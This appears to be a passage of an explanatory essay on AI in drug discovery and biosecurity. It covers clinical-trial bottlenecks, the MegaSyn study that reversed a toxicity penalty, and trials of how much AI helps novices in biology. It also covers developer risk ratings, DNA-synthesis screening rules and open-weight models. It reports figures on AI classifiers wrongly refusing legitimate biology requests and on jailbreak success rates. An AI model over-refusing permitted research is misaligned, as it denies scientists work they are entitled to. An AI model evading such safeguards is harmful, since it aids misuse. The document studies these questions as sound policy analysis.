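The length of trials limits how much time AI can save by speeding up early research. Suppose a drug programme takes 12 years, with 5 before human trials and 7 for trials and regulatory review. These numbers are illustrative but realistic. In June 2026 Amodei said a candidate typically spends 7 to 8 years in the American or European regulatory pipeline. If AI makes the early work *s* times faster, the programme takes 5/*s* + 7 years.

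| Scenario | Years before human trials | Years of trials and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Early work twice as fast | 2.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Early work ten times as fast | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Early work instantaneous | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Early work ten times as fast, trials and review in one year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

A tenfold speed-up of the early work would save four and a half years, which would matter a great deal to patients, but even infinitely fast discovery would save only another six months. The legal scholar Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi likewise write in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) that designing drugs ten times faster would cut the time from idea to pharmacy to little more than a year only if every other stage sped up as well.

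The last row is close to what Amodei assumes, and his forecast depends on that assumption. If curing a disease takes three tries, one after another, they would take 4.5 years at 1.5 years each, but 22.5 years at 7.5 years each.

To meet the video's deadline of November 2036, a drug that needs a 7.5-year programme would have to begin it by May 2029. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, it would have a year or two to work out what causes Alzheimer's and choose a treatment that succeeds at the first attempt. Treatments already in development could arrive earlier, but researchers chose those without powerful AI. According to Ramesh, Anthropic said in October 2026 that most of its drug work had not reached human testing. A candidate that entered trials in November 2026 and spent the full seven years in them would win approval in late 2033.

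Amodei replies that better drugs would shorten the seven years. In an interview, he speculated that trials might eventually take one year. Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster clinical trials, thinks he is confusing the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes to run, a distinction she makes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. However good the drug is, hospitals still have to recruit patients, and patients' bodies need time to respond and to develop side effects. Amodei is right that a trial of a powerful drug needs fewer patients, which would shorten recruitment, but this helps much less when the outcome takes years to appear.

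### Why choosing better candidates may matter more

About 10 per cent of the drugs that enter clinical trials eventually win approval, according to Teslo. If that share rose to 20 per cent, hospitals and companies that can test 100 candidates would produce about 20 medicines instead of 10, without running any trial faster.

A higher success rate in trials would also make it more likely that patients with a particular disease get a new drug. Suppose five unrelated drug candidates for the disease enter trials. The chance that at least one wins approval is 41 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance of success, and 67 per cent if each has a 20 per cent chance. The gain would be smaller if all five acted on the same target, because they would tend to fail together.

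Faster discovery without better quality could even create a queue for trials. If AI let companies produce ten times as many drug candidates of the same quality, they would need ten times as many trials to test them all, and suitable patients are limited in number. Amodei warns that AI will "jam or overload" the approval system unless governments reform it.

However, a high success rate doesn't guarantee new medicines. Teslo gives the example of osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Tests in rats predict the human response to osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and nearly 84 per cent of Phase III trials succeed, against about 58 per cent across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare enough that a trial typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. If AI improved candidates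 for every disease but left trials as they are, investors would still favour diseases whose trials give quick results. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 per cent.

### Faster trials without more capable AI

Governments and hospitals could shorten the seven years without waiting for better AI. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. In the United States, a company usually also has to apply to the FDA. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. The FDA could pilot the Australian system with ordinary small molecules, keep its present rules for riskier products such as new gene therapies, and compare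 injuries as well as starting dates.

Hospitals also cause delays. The Cancer Letter reports that Letai of the US National Cancer Institute thinks 150 days is too long to take to start a cancer trial, and wants cancer centres to accept a little risk. If each of three successive trials began 100 days sooner, the 12-year programme would finish about ten months earlier.

Surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as bone scans, used to predict how patients will fare, could save more time. But Teslo found that it took 12 years to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials, mainly because companies held the data separately, few funders wanted to pay and the official procedure was slow and opaque. A poor surrogate can also harm patients. In a 1990 trial, sodium fluoride raised patients' bone density but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and those who took it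 broke other bones more often.

Regulators could also drop trials that resolve no open question. In their Petrie-Flom Center article, Epstein and Niazi give the example of biosimilars, near copies of existing biological drugs. Laboratory analysis can often show that the copy matches the original so closely that another trial of its effectiveness adds little. By contrast, only a trial can show that a drug for an untested Alzheimer's mechanism helps patients. Epstein and Niazi want regulators to state which uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve, and to accept cheaper evidence that resolves the same uncertainty.

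Alternatives to animal tests would save time mostly in the five years before human trials. Amodei suggests that AI predictions of toxicity could replace tests in several species. Human cells grown in the laboratory could also replace some tests, and in 2025 the FDA announced a pilot in which selected makers of antibody drugs would rely mainly on non-animal methods. If these methods predict human reactions better than animals do, they would also raise the success rate of trials, which may matter more than the months saved. Amodei also proposes using records of other patients to replace part of a trial's comparison group. This would make recruitment easier but weaken the protection that randomisation gives against bias.

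Amodei and Teslo both want reform, but they disagree about early human trials. According to Transformer, Teslo wants more and faster trials, while Amodei wants regulators to demand less. Teslo's approach would produce the human data that future AI models need. Amodei's would save more time if AI predictions become reliable, but researchers can only check this by comparing the predictions with trial results.

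Reform alone would have to cut trials and review from seven years to two and a half to save as much time as AI might save by speeding up the early work tenfold. More modest reforms would still help, and the years they saved would not depend on how fast companies build frontier models. Cutting trials and review to five years would save two years whether the early work takes five years or six months.

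### From an approved drug to fewer deaths

An approved drug helps only the patients who receive it. Amodei argued in 2024 that medicines have an unusually good record of being used once they exist. That is broadly true in rich countries, although a treatment made separately for each patient, like Moderna and Merck's cancer therapy, may cost more than many health systems will pay. He also accepted that whether the world eradicates infectious diseases depends on poverty and inequality as well as technology.

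Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, points out that new treatments also have to pass through hospitals, insurers and procurement systems, each of which can reduce the benefit. Suppose a drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year if every suitable patient took it. If doctors diagnose 60 per cent of those patients in time and half of that group can get the drug, it prevents 3,000. Doubling the share of diagnosed patients who can get it would prevent another 3,000 deaths a year, as many as a second drug with the same potential benefit for a different disease, if rates of diagnosis and access were the same.

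A disease can keep killing people long after a cure exists. Doctors have been able to cure most cases of tuberculosis with antibiotics since the 1950s, but it still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poorer countries.

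## How tools for drug discovery can be misused

To design a safe medicine, a program has to predict which molecules would harm the body. Researchers train it on examples of toxic and harmless molecules, and it learns to rank new ones by their predicted toxicity. Chemists use the ranking to find molecules that are likely to be safe, but anyone with the program could use it to find the most toxic ones. Removing the program's ability to predict toxicity would make it worse at protecting patients.

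AI models of biology can also be misused. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that scientists used AI during the COVID pandemic to predict how the virus might escape people's immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Those predictions could also interest someone who wanted a virus to escape immunity. OpenAI tests for both helpful and harmful uses. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the safety document for a life sciences model, covers the model's skill in medicinal chemistry and its knowledge of biological risks.

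### The MegaSyn study

Fabio Urbina and colleagues reversed the toxicity penalty in MegaSyn, a molecule-design program that belongs to Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina. They did this for a 2021 conference run by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, whose organisers wanted to know how AI for drug discovery might be misused. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* describes how a thought experiment for the conference became a computational proof. Urbina and Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, published the result in 2022 with Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory and Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological weapons policy at King's College London.

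In under six hours, MegaSyn generated about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were new, and others were known chemical weapons, which suggests that at least some of the predictions were right. The exercise was close to the company's ordinary work. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers had already used MegaSyn to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body as a known chemical weapon. The researchers briefed the White House science office. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the study as a "wake-up call" for drug companies.

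The team did not make or test any of the 40,000 molecules, and nobody knows how many would be as toxic as predicted or how many a chemist could make. In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons. The objection is fair, because someone able to make such a weapon can already choose from known ones, and a longer list does not remove the main obstacle of making one. The study is better evidence of how little work it took to turn a medical tool to a harmful purpose. But the team were specialists using their own software, so it doesn't show much about what an amateur could do.

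### Advice and design

AI could help someone cause biological harm in two main ways. Advice from a general model, for example on why an experiment failed, could let more people attempt something that experts already know how to do. Designs from a specialised biological model might let experts do something that nobody could do before.

Specialised models are spreading quickly, and many are freely available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail, and 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get, so developers do not seem to have been holding back the riskier ones.

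Designing a dangerous organism is still much harder than designing a protein. Researchers have used the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of these viruses worked in the laboratory. But Chan and colleagues know of no published study confirming that a new human pathogen designed by AI worked. To be dangerous, a new genome would need several other properties at once, and today's genome models still reproduce some features of natural DNA poorly.

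General AI models and specialised biological tools may increasingly be used together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, warns that general AI agents may coordinate several biological tools across a whole project. In a harmless example, Anthropic's protein experiment of August 2026, a general model ran specialised design tools. A person who could not operate a specialised model alone might soon be able to ask a general one to do it.

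### Trials with novices

The earliest controlled studies found that AI gave people little extra help in planning attacks. Chan and colleagues describe a test by OpenAI with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. An exercise by the research institute RAND also found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI.

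*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that represented the steps of producing a virus, using a virus that does not cause disease.

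Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five with internet access but no AI (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. In the task of keeping human cells growing, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

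The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Fewer people succeeded than that, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The designers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

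AI made a much bigger difference to work that people do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. They randomly assigned the 47 participants with technical backgrounds to work with or without AI, while the other ten alternated between the two. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with the internet but no AI had taken four of the tests, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. The models often scored even higher by themselves, so the novices were probably not making full use of them.

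### Why test scores can mislead

The models in the laboratory trial had excellent test scores. On one test of troubleshooting in virology, the best model at the time answered 43.8 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 22.1 per cent for virologists answering within their own specialities. A model that outscores virologists on a test may still not help a student.

An expert who writes a test question has already decided which facts matter and put them in technical language, but a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model, and recognise a bad answer. Forty per cent of the AI group in Hong's trial never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to do something by hand.

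Test questions also tend to be tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that scientists deal with failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests based on published figures may miss. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) used 20 tasks built from the private records of drug discovery and genomics projects. It asked AI agents to choose the next experiment and compared their answers with what the laboratory had decided. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted past results well but rarely chose the right next step, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This weakness would make the agents less useful to attackers as well as to drug developers.

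Many older tests are now too easy to be informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the tests of eight AI developers and found that models had quickly reached the top scores on the public ones, but it is unclear what this implies about real danger. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated the test questions that still distinguish between models from those that no longer do. It found that models are still improving, mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

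### Why the laboratory result may be out of date

Many people took the result of Hong's trial as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks and found that this was only part of the explanation. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, so a lack of practical skill appeared to be the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used the wrong ones.

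By the new count, only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method. Twelve of them succeeded, a success rate of 41 per cent instead of 21 per cent. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so 41 per cent is probably too high for a typical novice. Still, the models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Newer models also answer badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift, but only running it would show how much.

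Automation could also reduce the need for practical skill. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. Few novices have access to such a robot, but commercial laboratories may give more people access in future.

### Experts and the developers' ratings

People who know some biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and spot wrong answers. In early 2026, Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctoral-level training on a planning task. Those with AI averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but none of the plans was fully workable. No public trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts in a physical laboratory. This is a serious gap because trained people are probably the first people AI could make dangerous.

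*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of another exercise, which Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Expert teams used the model to write research reports, and graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model exaggerated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. The time savings are estimates because no comparison group worked without AI.

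Developers use such results to rate their models. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 put the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2.

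OpenAI's scale is similar. Its "High" level covers models that could help novices create known threats, and its "Critical" level covers models that could help experts create new ones. As a precaution, OpenAI began treating some models as High in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that they could help a novice cause severe harm.

The small gains by novices in Hong's trial don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's models having passed CB-1. Anthropic was rating a model more than a year newer, and CB-1 concerns people with some technical background. A developer may also reasonably assume that a model is dangerous before anyone has shown that it is.

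A weakness of these ratings is that each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a revised threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have crossed that threshold. Outside tests are a partial check. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's newest model as highly capable in biology but not a distinct step beyond earlier models.

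In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The case fits the concern that trained people have the most to gain from AI, but "could support" leaves open whether the scientists intended harm.

### Whether AI favours defence or attack

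Defenders can use the same tools, and some people expect them to benefit more than attackers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's ability to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat. AI can help scientists design vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. It is also changing how health agencies watch for outbreaks, as the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina explains in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). Defenders have more money and people than attackers, and they can share data and test ideas openly, while attackers have to work in secret.

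Others think attackers have the advantage. Harvard's Belfer Center describes a threat created by an individual with minimal training, which a government could hardly foresee. The attacker chooses the time and the weapon, while the defender has to protect a whole population against many possible weapons. Designing vaccines faster may not help much. Moderna settled the design of its COVID vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but mass vaccination with any company's thoroughly tested vaccine didn't begin until December.

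Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI depends largely on what still limits them once it has sped up the computer work. Attackers still need practical skill and materials, though a new model that gives better advice could make up for some of the missing skill as soon as a company releases it. Defenders still need clinical trials, factories and a public willing to take the vaccine, which require money and political decisions as well as AI. Attackers could therefore gain first if governments wait for a crisis before acting, even if the same technology favours defence in the long run.

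Governments can reduce this disadvantage by preparing defences that work against many diseases, so that they do not need to know in advance what an attacker will choose. These defences include protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and routine monitoring for unfamiliar pathogens. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines detection and response with attribution, the ability to work out who carried out an attack. An attack is less tempting if the target country would probably contain it quickly and find the culprit.

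More biological research, even for defence, can also cause accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will bring hobbyists and poorly resourced laboratories into more ambitious work, where they might release something dangerous by mistake. A model that refuses malicious requests would not prevent such accidents, but better training and laboratory safety could, and they would also make it harder for outsiders to get dangerous material.

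## Safeguards aimed at biological misuse and what they cost researchers

Making a biological weapon with AI's help would require a model that knows the relevant biology, useful answers from it, and physical materials such as DNA. Developers can keep dangerous data out of a model's training, test the model before release, make it refuse some requests and reserve some abilities for vetted scientists. Companies that sell DNA can check each order and customer. All these safeguards hinder honest researchers to some degree, especially those who study dangerous pathogens, because their requests look most like an attacker's.

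### Limits on training data

Evo 2's developers trained the DNA model without the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals and plants, and it handles those viruses poorly. This safeguard is built in before release, so downloaded copies have it too. But it also makes Evo 2 less useful to scientists trying to predict which mutations will let a flu virus escape a vaccine.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar with fairly small general language models, removing documents about dual-use biology from their training data. The models then did much worse on questions about the missing subjects and about as well as before on unrelated ones, and they resisted substantial attempts to teach them the missing material. However, they could still use such information when it appeared in a prompt, so the protection is weaker for a model that can search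 the web. How much filtering hinders biologists depends on how much developers remove, because a filter that removes most of virology would also make the model less useful for vaccine research.

Holders of sensitive data can also control who sees it. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers published a study of how well DNA screening software recognises AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins. They deposited the sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that checks who is asking and why before it shares anything. Other scientists can still verify the findings, but they must apply and wait, and those outside well-known institutions may find it harder to qualify.

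### Tests before release

Developers do most of the testing themselves, sometimes with help from government institutes or outside groups such as SecureBio. The results can show that a model needs stronger safeguards or should not go on sale yet, but testing does not itself block anything.

Specialised biological models are harder to test than chatbots. Lu and Lewis point out that an expert can judge a written answer on a screen, while only a laboratory experiment can fully show whether a designed protein or genome works. Making a dangerous design to test it would itself be hazardous, so testers have to rely on substitutes. Computer checks might miss a dangerous design or flag a harmless one.

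Testing is also expensive. A large AI company can pay for a biosecurity team, but a university group that builds a protein model usually can't. Lu and Lewis therefore want governments to develop standard tests and provide central assessments, which governments could then require developers to use. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, to work with security agencies and research institutions on tests for national-security risks, including biological ones. But the administration also proposed cutting the budgets of CAISI and its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.

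The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but many specialised biological models probably fall outside that requirement.

### Refusals

Once a model is in use, its developer can make it decline dangerous requests, or can run a separate program, called a classifier, that blocks them. Refusals mainly hinder people who lack the knowledge to do without the company's model. Refusals work less well when a vaccine researcher and an attacker would ask the same question.

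The best public figures on wrongful refusals come from the developers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent in automated tests. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

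An average increase of 0.38 points could mean a much larger increase for biologists, because ordinary users rarely ask about virology. Suppose 2 per cent of requests concern biology and all the extra refusals fall on those. The classifier would then block 19 per cent of biology requests, enough to make the model unreliable for a working biologist. In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer version that refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would be 2.5 per cent of biology requests on the same assumption. The real share could be higher or lower, and outsiders can't tell unless developers publish refusal rates for legitimate requests in each field, such as virology or toxicology, instead of one average for all users.

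If a classifier wrongly stops an AI agent halfway through a long analysis, a scientist may have to redo the work by hand or move it to a model with weaker safeguards.

### Verified access for biologists

Companies can reduce wrongful refusals by checking who the user is. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a special access programme that gives vetted customers, in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences, a less restricted version of its models. Anthropic can also exempt trusted customers from some of its biological safeguards. An immunologist who passes the checks could ask about a pathogen's proteins without setting off a filter meant for unvetted users.

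Credentials are better evidence of competence than of good intentions. Trained people probably have the most to gain from AI, and the users Anthropic blocked in September 2026 were scientists. A company therefore still has to monitor how vetted customers use the model, but some drug makers may not want an outsider to see their unpublished work. An access scheme also offers little protection if someone steals a vetted user's account.

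Little public evidence shows how well these schemes work. It would help to know how many scientists apply, how long they wait, and how often the model still refuses them after approval. A large drug company has lawyers and biosafety staff to complete an application, while a doctoral student, a start-up or a laboratory in a poor country may not. If approval takes months, the restrictions hinder those researchers most, even though the schemes were supposed to spare them.

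### Screening DNA orders and customers

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence, and some laboratories make their own with benchtop machines. A supplier can compare each order with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a good reason to want it. This screening happens just before a digital design is made into DNA, so it works whichever AI model produced the design, and even if no AI was involved. It adds some expense and delay for honest buyers, mostly when they need a gene from a dangerous pathogen and have to explain why.

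American screening was voluntary for years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from government guidance in 2010, through industry standards, to an April 2024 framework that required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed EO 14292, an order on biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Two months later, the AI Action Plan called for enforcing screening instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances, and for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

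The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Pressure for a binding rule had grown in the meantime. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes a June appeal by scientists, technologists and former White House officials for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Amodei and Altman were among the signers.

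Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. These suppliers must:

- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, through screening software that NIST has verified;
- verify customers' identities and report flagged orders to the authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

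New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rules take full effect in October 2027, so laboratories have most of a year to prepare. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, which should spare laboratories from judging suppliers themselves.

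The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Many suppliers may screen every customer because that is simpler, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, includes further reservations from Kevin Esvelt of MIT and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins. Esvelt welcomes the policy but finds some of its wording vague and notes that orders below 50 nucleotides are not screened. Gronvall is concerned that the policy covers only new benchtop machines and merely encourages trade-ins for the many already in use. She is also concerned that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA.

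Esvelt also expects a great deal of extra work for the biosafety officers who oversee research at universities. The penalties may add to that work by leading universities to demand more paperwork than the policy requires. A researcher who violates the policy can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and NTI warns that one person's violation can count against the whole institution. Slow verification could also cause delays. NIST has to write the standards and test the screeners, but its duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that it has a lot to do in a short time.

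AI also makes screening harder, because a newly designed protein may work like a known toxin without closely resembling it. The Microsoft study found that existing software missed many such designs. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work, as judged by predictions rather than laboratory results. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, SynthID Bio, in which Google DeepMind puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A supplier that found the mark would know that an AI tool had designed the order. But only cooperative developers would add it, so an unmarked sequence could come from nature, a human designer or an AI model without the feature.

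*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets three targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and DNA should stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. Measuring all three would show whether better security was making DNA more expensive or harder for scientists to get.

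### Rules on dangerous research

The May 2025 order also led to stricter rules on experiments. In July 2026 the White House approved a policy on high-risk life sciences research that replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use research, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy covers laboratory work, not the release of AI models, though Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that it also calls on officials to monitor dangers from AI.

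Scientists don't yet know how much the new U.S. rules on risky pathogen research will hinder their work, because they don't know how officials will interpret them. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, said the rules could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall thinks they are meant to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research. Even if she is wrong, a scientist who can't tell whether a project is allowed may choose one that clearly is, and the public would lose research that nobody meant to forbid.

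### Bills in Congress and the EU proposal

The United States needs a new law to reach privately funded buyers. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) made this argument soon after the May 2025 order, which asked for legislative proposals within 180 days. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending in late 2026. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into a single bill that covers every supplier, whoever the customer is, and gives the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Major American DNA companies support a law for the whole market, partly because it would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks. Any bill this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in January 2027, and NTI hopes the next Congress will act early.

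In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects gridlock to be an obstacle and warns that the industry could gain too much influence over the rules. She also thinks that American requirements could spread abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep American customers.

The European Commission proposed the EU's first dedicated rules in December 2025, as part of a Biotech Act that is otherwise mostly about helping the industry grow. The European Commission argues that differing national rules raise companies' costs as well as weakening prevention, so one set of rules could reduce the burden on a supplier that sells in several countries. The trade association AseBio (2026) analysed the biosecurity chapter in detail. Its main differences from the American policy are in who must comply and how closely suppliers must examine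 customers:

| | US policy (NTI) | Proposed EU Biotech Act (AseBio) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Federally funded life sciences researchers and the suppliers they use | All businesses that sell benchtop machines or sequences of concern in the EU |
| Minimum length | 50 nucleotides | Generally 50 nucleotides, with an added check across a customer's orders over 12 months |
| Customer checks | Verification of the customer | Identity, affiliation, intended use and legitimate need, normally once every five years |
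| Penalties | Loss of federal funding, for up to five years | Fines of up to 5 per cent of turnover |
| Position in December 2026 | Adopted, with full effect in October 2027 | Proposal |

The test of legitimate need is more demanding than an identity check. A supplier would check the customer's publications or track record, and whether they have suitable facilities and biosafety arrangements. An established virologist could pass easily, but a new company with no publications might struggle. Under the five-year rule, though, the company would not have to repeat the process for every order.

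The EU proposal also includes an advisory group of up to 25 independent experts, who would monitor biological AI models, develop good practice for their use, and issue alerts about suspect models that the AI Act doesn't cover. The group could advise the Commission but could not ban models. EU ministers agreed on a companion directive in June 2026 (Euronews, *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive*, 2026), but the screening rules are in a separate regulation.

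### What open-weight models change

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run and modify it. Refusals and verified access give little protection, because the developer can't see users' requests or close their accounts. The developer also can't recall the copies if someone later discovers a danger. Limits on training data hold up better, though a determined user can train the model further on the missing data. Releasing the weights doesn't affect DNA screening.

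Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because developers can't withdraw them afterward. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, to see what a skilled attacker might achieve. That version was less capable than the company's closed model o3 and added little to what other open models could already do. This was a sensible test of one release, but a standard based on existing open models can loosen over time, since each release raises the baseline for the next.

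Open models also have advantages for medicine. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to a company, and a scientist can adapt one to a rare disease or check exactly how it produced a result. Restricting all of them would sacrifice much of this benefit. Most biological tools pose little danger, so it makes more sense to restrict only the few with worrying capabilities. But most of the potentially dangerous tools in the survey that Chan and colleagues cite are already fully open source, so it is too late to restrict many of them.

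Open models also make strict refusals in closed models less useful. If a freely available model can answer a dangerous question, refusing to answer it in a closed model stops fewer attackers but frustrates just as many biologists. Companies would then have good reason to relax that refusal, though they would still have reason to guard abilities that no open model has yet.

### Spending on benefits as well as limiting risks

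Lu and Lewis object that comparing AI's total risks with its total benefits distracts governments from increasing the benefits. They want governments to pay for neglected treatments, back projects as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, train people in both biology and computer science, and monitor where AI could help sooner.

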